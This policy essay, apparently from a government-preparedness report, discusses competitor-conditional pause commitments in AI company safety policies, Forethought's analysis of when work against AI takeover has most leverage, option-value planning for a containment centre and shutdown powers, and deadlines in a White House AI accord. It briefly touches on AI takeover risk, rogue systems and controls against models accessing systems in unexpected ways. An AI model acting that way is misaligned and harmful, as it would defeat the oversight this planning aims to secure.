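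Since version 3, some of Anthropic's strongest promises have depended on what its competitors do. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor near that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies have similarly advanced AI and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. OpenAI's framework similarly allows OpenAI to relax a requirement after a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

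Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on the whole industry. It says that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. It also argues that some protections are beyond any single company, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

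The argument about security is strong, but it is an argument for governments to prepare, since only they can supply that help. The argument about pausing is weaker. A company that pauses alone might well achieve little, but every company can give that reason for continuing, so none of them ever has to stop. When Anthropic changed the policy, it said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

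The emergency office should therefore not count a company's pause as part of its warning time. If the office schedules a 12-month security upgrade around a six-month pause, and the company cancels the pause after a rival's release, the upgrade will be late. Only a pause that the law requires of everyone would be safe to count.

### Spending early or late

A government with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save until it knows more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) addresses a version of this question for people trying to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In the paper, "leverage" is how much good an effort does if AI research becomes fully automatic by a given date, regardless of how likely that date is.

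Many people think preparations should focus on the earliest dates for full automation, because few others are preparing for them and the danger is greater. Forethought accepts both points but adds that a later date leaves more time to raise money, train researchers and learn what works. It also estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if full automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. If the difference is 50%, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

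Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Money is different because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and later it may be possible to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. Forethought concludes that takeover work has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away, with direct work suited to the early part of that range and funding to the later part.

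Forethought calls this a rough research note and is not very confident in it. The comparison also depends on contestable judgements about which countries should have influence over the future. Its case for saving applies less well to a government. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds some of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, resources multiply by two to six in eight years, but an emergency office whose budget lapses every spring doesn't benefit from that growth.

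Still, the office should treat people and money differently. It should hire experienced staff early, because they are scarce and can start on the most urgent work, and keep part of its equipment budget for later. Forethought itself warns that some work for late dates can't be delayed without some loss. Ord recommends a similar mix for different reasons, giving early dates extra attention without abandoning slow projects.

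### Steps that can stop or grow

Instead of building everything now or waiting, the office can often spend a little to shorten its lead time. The $2 billion containment centre in the earlier example would avert $40 billion of losses, so at a 5% probability of those losses, it only breaks even. Suppose the office's estimate is 5% now, but it expects new evidence within a year to move the probability to either 1% or 9%, with equal chances. If it waits for that evidence before starting any work, it will finish too late.

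For an extra $0.1 billion, it could design the centre and secure a site now, and still finish in time if it began building next year. If the probability were then 9%, it would build, for a net gain of $1.6 billion (0.09 × 40 − 2), and at 1% it would stop. The average gain is $0.8 billion, or $0.7 billion after paying for the design and site, while the average gain from building the whole centre immediately is zero.

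The advantage disappears if the evidence doesn't come. If the probability were still 5% a year later, the office would have spent $0.1 billion and learned nothing, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's biology tests. Before paying to keep an option open, the office should therefore state what evidence it expects and by when.

Laws can also be staged. The British parliament often passes acts with sections that take effect only when a minister brings them into force. It could debate a shutdown power and its safeguards now, and leave the power inactive until an agreed trigger is met. That would reduce the 22 months in the earlier example to perhaps a few weeks. But a government could activate the power for bad reasons, so parliament might require its own vote within days of activation.

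A permanent team can start with a dozen people and grow, provided that the office has already arranged the security clearances, which take longer than the hiring. But steps that can't be undone, such as a company publishing a model's files or a government telling its rivals how it detects rogue systems, need much stronger evidence at the start.

### Dates instead of triggers

The United States has recently tried a simpler method of setting dates without waiting for agreement on the danger. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the signatories weren't accepting a forecast about machines smarter than people.

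The September text had four commitments and no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the White House published dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
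| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant, among other things, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support these controls without changing their forecasts. The controls are useful against today's models, cheap for companies of this size, and a base for stronger measures if AI improves quickly.

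The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the September terms as "police yourselves". The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with weak ones.

Fixed dates also take no account of how fast AI is moving. The deadline for minimum standards is 124 days after the signing, and if the recent trend continues, the length of the tasks that AI can finish will slightly more than double in that time. A sensible accord would combine dates for the basic work with capability triggers for anything more demanding. But dates have a clear advantage over the thresholds in company policies because they leave little room for ambiguity about, for example, whether a company has hired an auditor by 1 January 2027.
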